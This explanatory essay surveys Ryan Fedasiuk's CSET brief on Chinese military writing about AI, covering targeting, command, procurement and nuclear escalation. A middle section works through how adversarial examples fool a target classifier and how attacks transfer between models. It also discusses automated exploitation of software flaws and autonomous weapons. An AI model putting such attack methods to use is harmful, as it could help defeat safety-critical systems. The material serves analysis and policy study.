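# Ryan Fedasiuk's Survey of Chinese Military Writing on AI and Future War

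## What the brief is and what it was based on

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* is a policy brief by the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, published in August 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Fedasiuk read 58 Chinese journal articles about artificial intelligence (AI) and future weapons. He found that the writers expected AI to help militaries detect and strike targets, and to make the nuclear relationship between China and the United States less stable. They also believed that the United States was ahead, and sometimes credited it with more than public reporting could support. Fedasiuk attributes these views to one body of writers rather than to rival camps.

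Fedasiuk was a research analyst at the centre, where his work included military AI and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology, according to CSET's page on him. He advised the US State Department on relations with China from 2022 to 2024. He is now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, according to the Federalist Society's page on him.

### The Chinese military and its three stages

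The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a study from a German foreign-policy institute, describes it as the army of the Communist Party, not of the state, and says its primary task is to secure the Party's rule. Officers who publish on the PLA's future are therefore writing about an arm of the ruling party, which somewhat affects how freely they can write.

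Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into successive but overlapping stages, which Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, lists as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (智能化). Mechanization means equipping troops with vehicles, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, networks and digital information link forces and guide precision strikes. In intelligentized warfare, AI becomes central to sensing, deciding and striking. For example, a mechanized missile unit drives to its firing position and hears about its target over the radio. An informatized unit receives the target's coordinates from a drone through a data link. In an intelligentized force, software would identify the target in the drone's images and propose which launcher should fire.

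Xi Jinping, China's leader and chairman of the commission that commands the PLA, gave the last stage its political weight in October 2017. In his report to the Communist Party's 19th congress, he told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and urged it to speed up intelligentization. The plan's later goals were vaguer, with modernization to be basically complete by 2035 and "world-class forces" to follow by the middle of the century. Within days, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a prominent advocate of military AI, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the curve, an image from motor racing. The idea is that a latecomer has its best chance when technology changes direction and the front-runner's investment in older technology counts for less.

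When the brief came out, the PLA was still finishing the first stage, mechanization, though the journal authors within it were writing about the third. Wuthnow (2020), in testimony to a US congressional commission, quoted a New Year's editorial in the PLA's own newspaper promising that the military would "basically achieve mechanization by 2020".

They also had little official text to work from. According to Bresnick, the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare by 2024, and the existing definitions were deliberately vague. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) describes how advances in AI had intensified a debate inside the PLA over whether the move to intelligentized warfare would be revolutionary, which depended on how far the technology developed. The PLA has continued to pursue this ambition since the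 brief, and Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* traces its current push to the Party's next congress, the 20th, in 2022.

### Strategic stability and the second strike

Half of Fedasiuk's subject is nuclear strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has good reason to strike first or to fear that its rival will. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. When both sides have that ability, neither gains from a surprise attack, because the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities.

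A small arsenal has to stay hidden, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and its rival can find and destroy 80 percent of them in a first strike. The 40 that survive are enough to deter almost anyone. If better sensors raise the rival's success rate to 98 percent, only four survive, and missile defences might stop those. A country with 2,000 warheads would still have 40 after the same 98 percent loss.

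Chinese strategists have traditionally approached the problem as the side with the smaller arsenal. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a review by an American research organisation, found that most Chinese authors see their country as a "medium" nuclear power. They argue that it need not match the "great" ones so long as each side remains vulnerable to the other. Many of them historically thought a small stockpile could achieve this, and they credit mutual vulnerability with letting China keep its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. If the stronger power starts to undermine that vulnerability, the weaker one has to upgrade its forces to keep up, and an arms race follows.

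Seen this way, AI is a nuclear issue even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. Software that helps an opponent find missile launchers changes the percentage in the example above, and that percentage matters more when the arsenal is smaller.

### The articles and the framework

The 58 articles date from 2016 to 2020, so the earliest predate Xi's speech and all of them predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. The authors were most interested in older kinds of applications: intelligent munitions, drones, and software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding and watching an opponent's forces.

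Fedasiuk drew on writing by PLA officers, defence industry engineers, and academics at leading Chinese universities, whom he chose because they were involved in developing and deploying AI day to day. He calls them all "experts", a convenient label for people who know quite different things. An engineer at a missile institute can say with some authority whether a guidance system works, but is guessing about whether it would frighten Washington into a rash decision. A professor of international relations has the opposite problem. It therefore matters which kind of expert is meant by the phrase "Chinese experts believe".

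To compare such different texts, Fedasiuk built a framework for assessing their arguments about how AI affects military capabilities and strategic stability. For example, a claim that image recognition will find warships faster would be an argument about capabilities, while a worry that faster detection leaves the other side too little time to think would be about stability. One author can make both arguments in the same article without contradiction, so a survey of arguments suits the material better than a count of who is for or against AI.

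The brief's 58 articles are good evidence that an argument circulates among Chinese specialists, but weak evidence of what share of the PLA believes it. By Bresnick's estimate, Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles that bear on the subject, and later researchers have read more of them. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, for instance, draws on 140 articles. In the executive summary, Fedasiuk words the results as tendencies, which is about right for a collection of this size: the experts "tend to" overestimate American capabilities, and "most often" argue that AI raises the risk of miscalculation or escalation or reduces the ability to retaliate.

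### Why Fedasiuk read journals, and how far to trust them

Fedasiuk had two reasons for looking below the level of official strategy. First, he writes that high-level plans are "poor indicators of AI development in practice". A national plan can call for the military to speed up intelligentization without showing whether any laboratory has the data to train a system that recognises tanks. Second, sceptics can dismiss public statements from Beijing as "cheap talk". In game theory, this means a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and is not bound by. A government that wants to impress a rival will announce great progress in military AI whether or not it has made any, so the rival learns little from the announcement.

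In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early and influential study of Chinese military AI, Kania (2017) had already looked beyond the official documents and used Chinese academic articles. Fedasiuk's addition was to take a defined set of such articles and ask the same questions of each.

A journal article is also cheap talk, since an engineer who predicts that drone swarms will dominate the wars of the 2030s faces no penalty if they don't. But cheap talk can still carry information when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, and a Chinese engineer writing in Chinese for other Chinese engineers has more reason to be understood by them than to fool a reader in Washington. Bresnick uses the same reasoning in judging it unlikely that such authors would deliberately misrepresent technologies.

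There is decent evidence that Chinese military writing varies with its audience. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, tracked slogans the PLA uses to criticise itself. The harshest, the "Five Incapables" of 2015, holds that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. More than 500 articles in the PLA's newspaper used this slogan or one of four like it between 2006 and 2018. China's defence white papers, which are written for foreign readers, contain none of these slogans. In testimony the same month, Blasko noted that bad news rarely reaches China's English-language publications. If the self-criticism were a trick to make foreigners complacent, one would expect the PLA to translate it.

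However, Blasko's evidence comes from a newspaper, and units study such articles in compulsory political sessions, so it supports trust in the journals only by analogy. It also shows that writing for a home audience can have its own purpose, since PLA leaders cite the slogans to justify exercises and training programmes.

The journals have their own version of this problem, and it seems to me more serious than the risk of foreign-directed deception.

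Chinese experts may be tempted to exaggerate the gap with the United States when they write for readers in Beijing. Fedasiuk found that they often cite this gap as a reason to spend more on AI and intelligent weapons, and some of them work for the organisations that would receive the money. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* opens with the example of Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, who writes that American research plans aim to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang may well believe this, but a defence contractor's employee would have reason to write it in any country and under almost any balance of power.

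Secrecy also limits the method. Klon Kitchen reviewed the brief in *The Kitchen Sync*, his technology newsletter for the American outlet The Dispatch, in the month it appeared. He called it excellent and thought its method helpful for "cutting through the bluster of official statements", but he also thought it certain that China and the United States were both developing secret AI tools and weapons to hold back until a war began. He gave no examples, and any real ones would be secret. His objection is sound, but it weakens some of Fedasiuk's findings more than others. A secret Chinese weapon could change the answer to whether China is behind, but not what a university professor thinks about escalation. Fedasiuk also measured the experts' overestimates of US capabilities against open-source reporting, so some of those experts were less wrong than they appear if the Pentagon has more than it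 admits.

Even a candid and well-informed author may have no influence. Fedasiuk's note on cheap talk cites an article by Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military, who is more cautious about academic writing than the brief's use of his article might suggest. In *Deciphering China's Intentions* (The Asan Forum, 2019), Wuthnow warns that outsiders can't tell how closely such writing resembles the Party's internal thinking, and that well-informed experts are hard to distinguish from merely prolific ones. He finds the writing most useful for interpreting official policy and for studying questions the Party has not yet settled. Intelligentized warfare, which was vaguely defined, was one such question. Bresnick adds that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications, so the articles foreigners can find have already been filtered.

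That filter has probably tightened. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, writes that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949, and Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, collects work on how to study the country as access to its data shrinks. The restrictions on access suggest that Beijing thinks foreigners were learning something from open sources. They also make it harder to assume that Chinese authors today write only for Chinese readers, which was a safer assumption for the articles Fedasiuk read.

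The best available check on the writing is to compare it with what the PLA does. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, recommend comparing the PLA's self-assessments with the actions it takes and the options it passes up. Fedasiuk took a step in that direction in October 2021, when he and his colleagues at CSET published a study of nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020, the last year the journal articles cover.

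## The view that AI will improve detection, strikes and command

The experts in Fedasiuk's survey expected AI to improve detection and strikes, mainly through intelligent munitions, drones, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance software. According to CSET, they also thought machine learning would lower the cost of deploying force and of signalling to opponents through shows of force. For example, a country could warn off a foreign warship by flying a drone past it, which puts no pilot at risk and is cheaper to lose than a crewed aircraft.

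### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) lists them as finding a target, fixing it (locating and identifying it), tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, striking, and assessing the damage. The example of a hypothetical American destroyer in the Philippine Sea shows where AI might help.

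Finding the destroyer means searching satellite images of mostly empty water. Detection software can mark the few patches that might contain a ship, so analysts check only those. The time saved matters because the area the ship could have reached grows with the square of the delay between the image and the sighting. A destroyer at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so after an hour's delay it could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres. If software cuts the delay to six minutes, the circle shrinks to about 97 square kilometres.

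A classifier must then tell the destroyer from the merchant ships around it. A classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each possible label, such as "warship". *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) mentions papers by PLA units and defence engineers whose programs recognised targets with more than 80 percent accuracy. That may not be enough at sea. Suppose an area holds five warships and 195 merchant ships, and the classifier labels 80 percent of each kind correctly. It would identify four of the warships, but it would also label 39 merchant ships as warships.

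A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If a radar classifier is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the ships that both programs mark will include about three warships and eight merchant ships. Combining sensors in this way is called data fusion, and it sometimes misses a real warship.

Intelligent munitions use AI in the strike itself. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and in that time the destroyer can move 37 kilometres. The missile therefore needs either updated coordinates during flight or a seeker that can search for the ship and distinguish it from decoys and waves. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy, whom Fedasiuk and his co-authors quote, consider deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) an effective way to make missiles more accurate. After the strike, a drone can photograph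 the damage, and software can estimate whether a second missile is needed.

Drones could also attack. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's 2021 survey for CNA, found that Chinese writers discussed swarms more often than any other type of unmanned operation. One of these writers imagines thousands of cheap drones attacking together until expensive air defences run out of ammunition. Others instead expect AI to make each unit so effective that armies need fewer of them.

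### Faster decisions and paralysed opponents

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey also gives a fuller picture of what Chinese writers expect AI to do for command, as does *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer. Both draw largely on the PLA's newspaper and other official media instead of technical journals, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that opinions in such outlets may not match what the technology can do.

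Chinese writers often use the OODA loop, an American model of combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Informatized warfare sped up the passing of information, and some of them conclude that deciding is now the slowest step. They expect AI to speed up the whole cycle, with some decisions taking milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Nanoseconds are implausible, because light travels only 30 centimetres in one nanosecond, which is too short a time for a command system to receive data from a sensor across the room. It is much more plausible that software could do in seconds some of the work that takes a headquarters staff hours.

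Decision support software does this work and leaves the decision to a human. One common task is matching weapons to targets. Suppose launcher A has a 90 percent chance of hitting ship X and an 80 percent chance of hitting ship Y, while launcher B has a 70 percent chance against X and only 20 percent against Y. Firing A at Y and B at X hits 1.5 ships on average. The more obvious choice, using A against X, where it is strongest, leaves B to fire at Y and lowers the average to 1.1. With ten launchers and ten ships, there are more than 3.6 million ways to assign one launcher to each ship, too many for an officer to compare by hand. Ordinary mathematical software can solve simple versions of this problem without machine learning, so AI would be more useful for estimating the percentages.

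Dahm thinks Western assessments pay too much attention to autonomous weapons that kill people and destroy equipment. In his account, the PLA's strategy is to disable an opponent's information networks first, then destroy the isolated units with long-range weapons. If the first stage works well enough, the second may hardly be necessary. In the first stage, an attacker could jam a destroyer's satellite link, for instance, or feed false positions into the network that connects it to other ships, so that it has to fight alone. Dahm thinks these networks are so large and change so quickly that only AI could analyse and attack them in real time.

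He also disputes the common belief that Chinese units would be helpless without orders from above. PLA theorists hope to build command into the design of weapons and the plans officers write before a war, so that a unit or machine that loses contact can continue without new orders. AI would help calculate these plans. This approach depends on a rather optimistic view of war as a scientific process whose outcomes can be calculated, which Dahm traces to the PLA's Marxist-Leninist heritage.

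### Who decides

Most of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020 want humans to stay in command, mainly at the strategic level, where leaders decide when to start fighting, what the plan is and when to stop. Many would give humans only limited control over the machines at the tactical level. In the destroyer example, a general would decide to attack American warships in a certain area, and a missile might choose the destroyer. A promise to keep humans in command therefore doesn't rule out weapons that select their own targets.

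The writers differ on how much control humans should keep. One insists that commanders at every level must personally make decisions and issue combat orders, and that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have humans choose targets, assign missions and define success, then let the weapons carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment by themselves.

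The Chinese writers' reasons for keeping humans in charge draw heavily on Marx and Mao. Mao taught that people, not weapons, decide wars, and several of the writers apply this to AI. They argue that humans will still have to invent, build and manage machines, however good the machines become. They also argue that war remains a conflict between people and that its purpose is to influence a human enemy. One author points out that the PLA has beaten better-equipped opponents through flexible tactics, and argues that machines can't imitate these.

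A minority of the writers expect machines to take over decision-making. One points to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and concludes that systems able to teach themselves strategy will take people "out of the loop". Another predicts that the roles will reverse, with humans supporting machines' decisions. Two sceptics in the survey make the good objection that both players in Go can see the whole board, while a commander has incomplete and contradictory information.

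It is hard to tell whether the majority believe what they write. According to Dahm, Chinese analysts are instructed always to place humans in the dominant role, and an officer would be taking a risk by writing in the army's newspaper that Mao was wrong. The Party also has its own reason to prefer this view. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that a force of machines would benefit less from political indoctrination and the will to fight, which the PLA has traditionally counted among its advantages. Still, some writers published the opposite view in official outlets.

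### Fooling the classifier

According to CSET, the experts in the brief were also concerned that relying on AI would leave systems vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning system misread them.

A simplified classifier shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

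s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, w is its weight and b is a constant. If the score s is above zero, the program reports a warship. Suppose an image of a destroyer has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and scores +3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.0005, and together they lower it by 5. The score falls to −2, so the program no longer reports a warship, even though the picture looks the same to a human.

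Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because the changes would mostly cancel out. The attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. Real classifiers have many layers, but over very small changes they behave roughly like a single sum, so an attacker can calculate which direction to push each pixel. An attacker without access to the real classifier can train a substitute, since an image that fools one classifier often fools another.

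A ship's crew has a harder task because they can't edit the image inside an enemy missile. They would have to paint patterns on the deck or mount reflectors that work from many angles and distances and in different light. But they can prepare in peacetime, while the missile has seconds to identify the ship correctly.

The writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan read describe a broader version of the problem. Two of them call AI systems based on big data "extremely vulnerable to attacks" and think autonomous weapons may struggle with disguises and deception. They also consider AI inflexible, because it can solve only familiar kinds of problems and may respond badly to a new weapon or tactic. An opponent could exploit this by doing something unexpected, without using any mathematics.

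The second objection in the brief is that cyber weaknesses could threaten command and control. If the PLA links its sensors, headquarters and launchers into one network so that AI can use all the data, it gives the United States the same kind of target that the PLA hopes to attack in the strategy Dahm describes. Fedasiuk and colleagues see a possible solution in running the AI on the drone or missile itself, where it can keep working after the network fails. But headquarters may be unable to call back a weapon that is operating without a link.

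### What the PLA has tried to buy

These forecasts can be checked against procurement records. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and his co-authors collected more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published from the end of March to the beginning of December 2020. They searched the records by keyword and removed some results by hand, which left 343 public contracts related to AI or autonomy, or 1.9 percent of all public equipment contracts in the collection. Where the records listed a price, the average was about $240,000.

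Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA asks companies for proposals. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large share of those on command, communications, cyber operations, ISR and targeting. They did not count the requests by use, so the table's last column can show only what kinds of things the PLA wanted.

| Use | Contracts in 2020 | Requests in 2023 and 2024 |
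|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous vehicles | 121 | Mostly left for a later study, but one system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once |
| ISR | 63 | Data fusion, with many requests about ships and submarines |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Outside the study's main subject |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | Jamming of satellite signals, fake video, cyber tools |
| Simulation and training | 22 | Mostly left for a later study |
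| Command and control | 15 | Decision support, from world events down to single targets |
| Target recognition | 14 | Ships, submarines, ground targets and satellites |

The remaining 41 contracts did not clearly fit any of these uses.

Drones and ISR software, two of the three technologies the experts favoured, account for more than half of the contracts. The drone count is probably too high, because sellers call almost everything "intelligent" and the records seldom show whether an aircraft flies itself or has a remote pilot.

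Intelligent munitions, the third, are nearly absent from the records. Neither study has a category for them. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but they did find requests for software to help torpedoes home in on targets and missiles separate targets from background clutter. Fedasiuk and his co-authors think the largest AI projects are probably secret, so the records can't show whether the experts were right about munitions.

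Maintenance accounts for more contracts than command and target recognition combined, although it does not appear in CSET's summary of the brief. Software that predicts when an engine will fail is less exciting to write about than a drone swarm, but it is easier to build, and a mistake does less harm.

Chinese military writing about AI in command went well beyond what the PLA was publicly buying in 2020. Only 15 contracts concerned command, and the few with enough detail to judge seemed to be for systems that support human decisions rather than replace them. Decision support is far more prominent in the requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted programs that forecast political tensions from news and social media, combine intelligence about a target's location, and help commanders plan a response to a crisis. This suggests that demand for decision support grew but doesn't prove it, because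 the two studies collected different kinds of documents.

In the later study, Probasco and colleagues also say the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, a motive that the earlier writers avoided. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found no article that proposed using AI to remedy the failings listed in the PLA's "Five Incapables" slogan. Praising human creativity in a newspaper is easier than admitting that the army doesn't trust its own commanders. If making up for weak officers is the real motive, a nominal right to overrule the software may mean little, because the officers who most need its advice are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

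Dahm's argument about paralysing networks gets moderate support. Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that a plurality of the contracts relate to information operations and dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, but they count only 29 such contracts, or 8 percent, against 121 for vehicles. Some of the drones carry jamming equipment, which narrows the gap, but the published numbers do not support the claim of a plurality. The later requests do include tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications.

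The forecasts most closely match the PLA's requests when it comes to finding targets at sea. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and many dealt with submarines, where the United States has long had an advantage. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by their sound, combine sonar with other sensors, and predict water temperature, which affects how sound travels. But AI can only interpret the sound that reaches a sensor. *Harnessed Lightning* cites earlier CSET work that found autonomous undersea systems had "a long way to go", given the size of the ocean and the physics of sensing and communicating under water.

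A contract or request is evidence that somebody paid for or wanted a product, but not that the product worked. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to usable systems. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished equipment. The PLA may expect many of them to fail.

The requests also do little to address the experts' worry about adversarial examples. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for software for seeing through camouflage and for facial-recognition cameras with "anti-spoofing features", but none for making target classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation. Such work may be secret, or university laboratories may be doing it without a public request. If neither is true, the PLA is buying the capabilities its experts predicted faster than it is addressing the weakness they warned about.

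## The view that AI makes conflict between nuclear powers harder to control

According to CSET, the experts who expected AI to improve detection and strikes also expected it to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They most often raised two dangers, uncontrolled escalation and a weaker ability to retaliate. Either can occur without the other, since a country can lose its second-strike capability while its leaders understand what is happening, and two countries with secure arsenals can still go to war by mistake.

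Chinese scholars define strategic stability in different ways. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one group that uses the term in the narrow nuclear sense, but also counts a low incentive to join an arms race as part of it. A more holistic school treats nuclear weapons as just one factor in relations between states. An author from that school could write that AI undermines strategic stability without thinking that nuclear war has become much more likely.

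### Three American developments

The experts were particularly worried that American advances could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command and control, or leave China less time to respond to an imminent attack. CSET traces these fears mainly to the AGM-158C anti-ship missile, the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and software for decision support and training. Each harm clearly corresponds to one of these technologies, though a single technology could cause more than one harm.

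The AGM-158C is a stealthy long-range missile that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Navy and Air Force. Many anti-ship missiles send out radar pulses. According to *The Humble Brag*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the AGM-158C instead detects the emissions of enemy ships, which makes it harder to jam, and uses a heat-detecting seeker for the final approach.

Such missiles could overwhelm a ship. In a hypothetical case, a destroyer detects ten of them 25 kilometres away, flying at 900 kilometres an hour. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If the ship can shoot one down every 15 seconds, it stops six and four get through. If stealth halves the detection range, the ship has 50 seconds and stops only three.

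In January 2025, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that researchers at China Electronics Technology Group had simulated a similar attack. In the simulation, ten AGM-158Cs attacked a Chinese destroyer in the South China Sea. The destroyer jammed their radar receivers and satellite navigation, but their heat seekers still found it, and it sank. The simulation is weaker evidence of Chinese fear than it looks, partly because the researchers left out the destroyer's own defensive missiles and the aircraft that would normally support it. In RUSI's commentary, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal suggest that the publication may have been a boast, because a ship that can locate a stealthy missile well enough to jam it could also shoot at it. They also consider whether it was a sales pitch for the company's electronic warfare work.

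An anti-ship missile can't destroy a nuclear launcher in the mountains. One explanation for including such missiles in a discussion of nuclear stability is that Chinese authors now count more capabilities as strategic. CNA found recent writers arguing that technological change since the Cold War requires a broader definition of strategic capabilities.

Another explanation is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, weapons or communications. Yuan describes how a government may mistake an attack on its conventional systems for an attack on its nuclear ones. For example, American missiles might sink the destroyers guarding a Chinese naval base that nuclear-armed submarines also use. The American commander may intend only to win a conventional battle, while leaders in Beijing may see the start of a strike to disarm China. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which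 one side's deliberate act escalates the conflict without that side intending it.

Cyberattacks could reach command and control more directly. A program can feed unusual inputs to software until it misbehaves, work out whether the fault would let an outsider give the machine commands, and write code to exploit it. Alex Lewis Richter, in a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Chinese concern about such attacks on nuclear systems. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argue that they could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, because the victim has so little time to detect the attack and work out who is responsible. Another Chinese writer cites American efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face. AI also helps defenders find and repair the same flaws,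 so some of the writers expect a continuing race between attackers and defenders.

The attackers' tools have improved a great deal since the brief. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) cites a report by the American company Anthropic as evidence that traditional cybersecurity is "completely inadequate" against AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

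Decision-support software could give China less time to react even though the missiles fly no faster. If an American headquarters needs 12 hours to plan strikes on a group of mobile launchers and software cuts this to one, China loses 11 hours in which it might have noticed the preparations and moved the launchers. Training software could have a similar effect by giving crews more practice. Both kinds of software are hard to observe from outside. A satellite can photograph a new missile but not the planning software in a headquarters, so Chinese officers would have to guess how much time they had lost.

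### How better detection weakens retaliation

The earlier example of 200 warheads gave the attacker a single success rate. Splitting that rate into finding launchers and destroying them shows why better detection matters so much. The numbers are again purely illustrative. Suppose a country has N mobile launchers. An attacker finds a share f of them, and has a probability k of destroying each one it finds. The average number of survivors is:

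survivors = N × (1 − f × k)

If a defender has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it finds, an attacker that finds 30 will destroy 27 on average and leave 73. If AI helps it find 90, it will destroy 81 on average and leave 19. Better warheads would help the attacker much less, because if it still finds only 30 launchers, 70 survive even when every shot succeeds.

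Yuan reports a Chinese concern that AI will improve American missile defences as well as surveillance, so the missiles from the 19 surviving launchers might not all get through. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng. They argue more generally that AI can upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, even if it doesn't eliminate the ability to retaliate.

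This problem is worse because China doesn't know what share of its launchers the United States could find, and Washington has no reason to reveal this. A Chinese planner who thinks the share is probably 30 percent but can't rule out 90 percent may have to prepare for only 19 launchers surviving.

One possible response is to fire early. A government that has 100 launchers but expects only 19 to survive an attack is under pressure to act before the attack lands. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first forbids a surprise attack, but it does not rule out launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles and before they explode. The US Defense Department believes China is building the sensors for this. An American president who expects China to fire early also has a reason to strike even earlier. Chen and Zhu describe this dilemma as a choice between attacking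 prematurely and losing the war.

The other response is to build more weapons. If an attacker could find 90 percent of its launchers, the country in the example would need about 384 of them, instead of 100, for 73 to survive. A rival that sees almost four times as many launchers may not believe that they are only for retaliation. China's arsenal is growing quickly, but that does not prove that fear of AI is the cause, since it could be growing for several reasons.

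Hiding the launchers better would be cheaper. Chen and Zhu suggest attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors, in which case the adversarial examples that worried the experts in the brief would work in China's favour. But Chen and Zhu also warn that such measures can cause misjudgements and accidental escalation. For example, an American officer whose satellites suddenly stop finding launchers may conclude that China has dispersed them for war.

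Other Chinese writers doubt that an attacker could get close to 90 percent. According to a 2020 journal article that Richter cites, drones with conventional warheads would do little damage to reinforced silos and would struggle to find launchers hidden in mountain caves, and underwater drones could not cover enough ocean to track and destroy missile submarines. Another scholar is more worried about China's submarines, because China has fewer than the leading nuclear powers and they perform worse. Richter counts six in operation, compared with 14 American ones.

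The doubters have a strong practical point. The attacker in the example must know where nearly all the launchers are at the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the rest to move or fire. Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that stability can survive, partly because nuclear powers work so hard to harden and hide their forces. But the pressure to fire early depends on what leaders believe in a crisis, and they may not share the experts' confidence.

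### Escalation that nobody chose

So far the escalation has come from leaders making frightening but understandable choices, and AI could also take some of those choices away from them. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles about AI and future warfare, mostly by people who work for the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that dealt with escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control.

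Speed is one of the Chinese military writers' worries. Suppose two navies program their defences to answer any attack with one that is 50 percent larger. After ten rounds, the attacks are about 58 times the size of the first. Leaders have ten hours to call a halt if each round takes an hour, but only one minute if each takes six seconds.

Chinese military writers in Fedasiuk's survey also worry about handing decisions to machines. A commander who lets a drone swarm choose its own targets can't reliably promise the other side that the swarm won't attack a particular radar. Some think autonomous weapons could push opponents towards "infinite escalation".

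AI systems' behaviour is hard to explain, which adds to the problem. If a drone boat fires unexpectedly and its own engineers can't say why, the opponent is even less likely to know whether it malfunctioned or was ordered to fire. Some writers say that unexpected behaviour in nuclear command systems might cause an accidental nuclear conflict. Others expect competition to make such failures more common, since a country that fears falling behind may deploy a system before it has finished testing it.

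Official Chinese theory is more optimistic about controlling a crisis. PLA strategists write about "war situation control", the use of planning and technology to steer a conflict. Bresnick describes a belief in Beijing that crises create opportunities to gain on a competitor, and notes that PLA guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a useful way to reach political goals. For example, China might send a few ships to harass a foreign survey vessel, add more when it stays, and pull back once it leaves. This works only if each step has roughly the expected effect, and the academic authors think AI makes that less likely. Chinese theorists are less sure, though, that they could control a nuclear conflict, and in recent years they have become more cautious about controlling wars in general.

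Beijing's behaviour has been closer to the official theory. It cut military communication channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and the following year it did not take the US defence secretary's calls about a Chinese spy balloon. If Beijing had been very afraid of losing control, it would probably have kept communicating in both cases.

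Bresnick does not treat the articles as official guidance and sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its approach. Some of the disagreement may exist because most of the official theory is older than the military use of AI. The articles show that people inside the PLA's institutions can publish doubts about an assumption behind its crisis policy.

Even if China's leaders came to share those doubts, they might not become more careful. When both sides believe a crisis could run out of control, the side more willing to start one gains leverage. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because humans have less control over them.

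### AI in nuclear command

More recent Chinese writing examines nuclear command, control and communications, the system that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the launchers. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Chinese strategists see AI as a "double-edged sword" for this system. AI could speed up reactions, give leaders a clearer picture of events and make the system more resilient. For instance, if software sorts the warning data in one minute instead of six, leaders gain five minutes to think.

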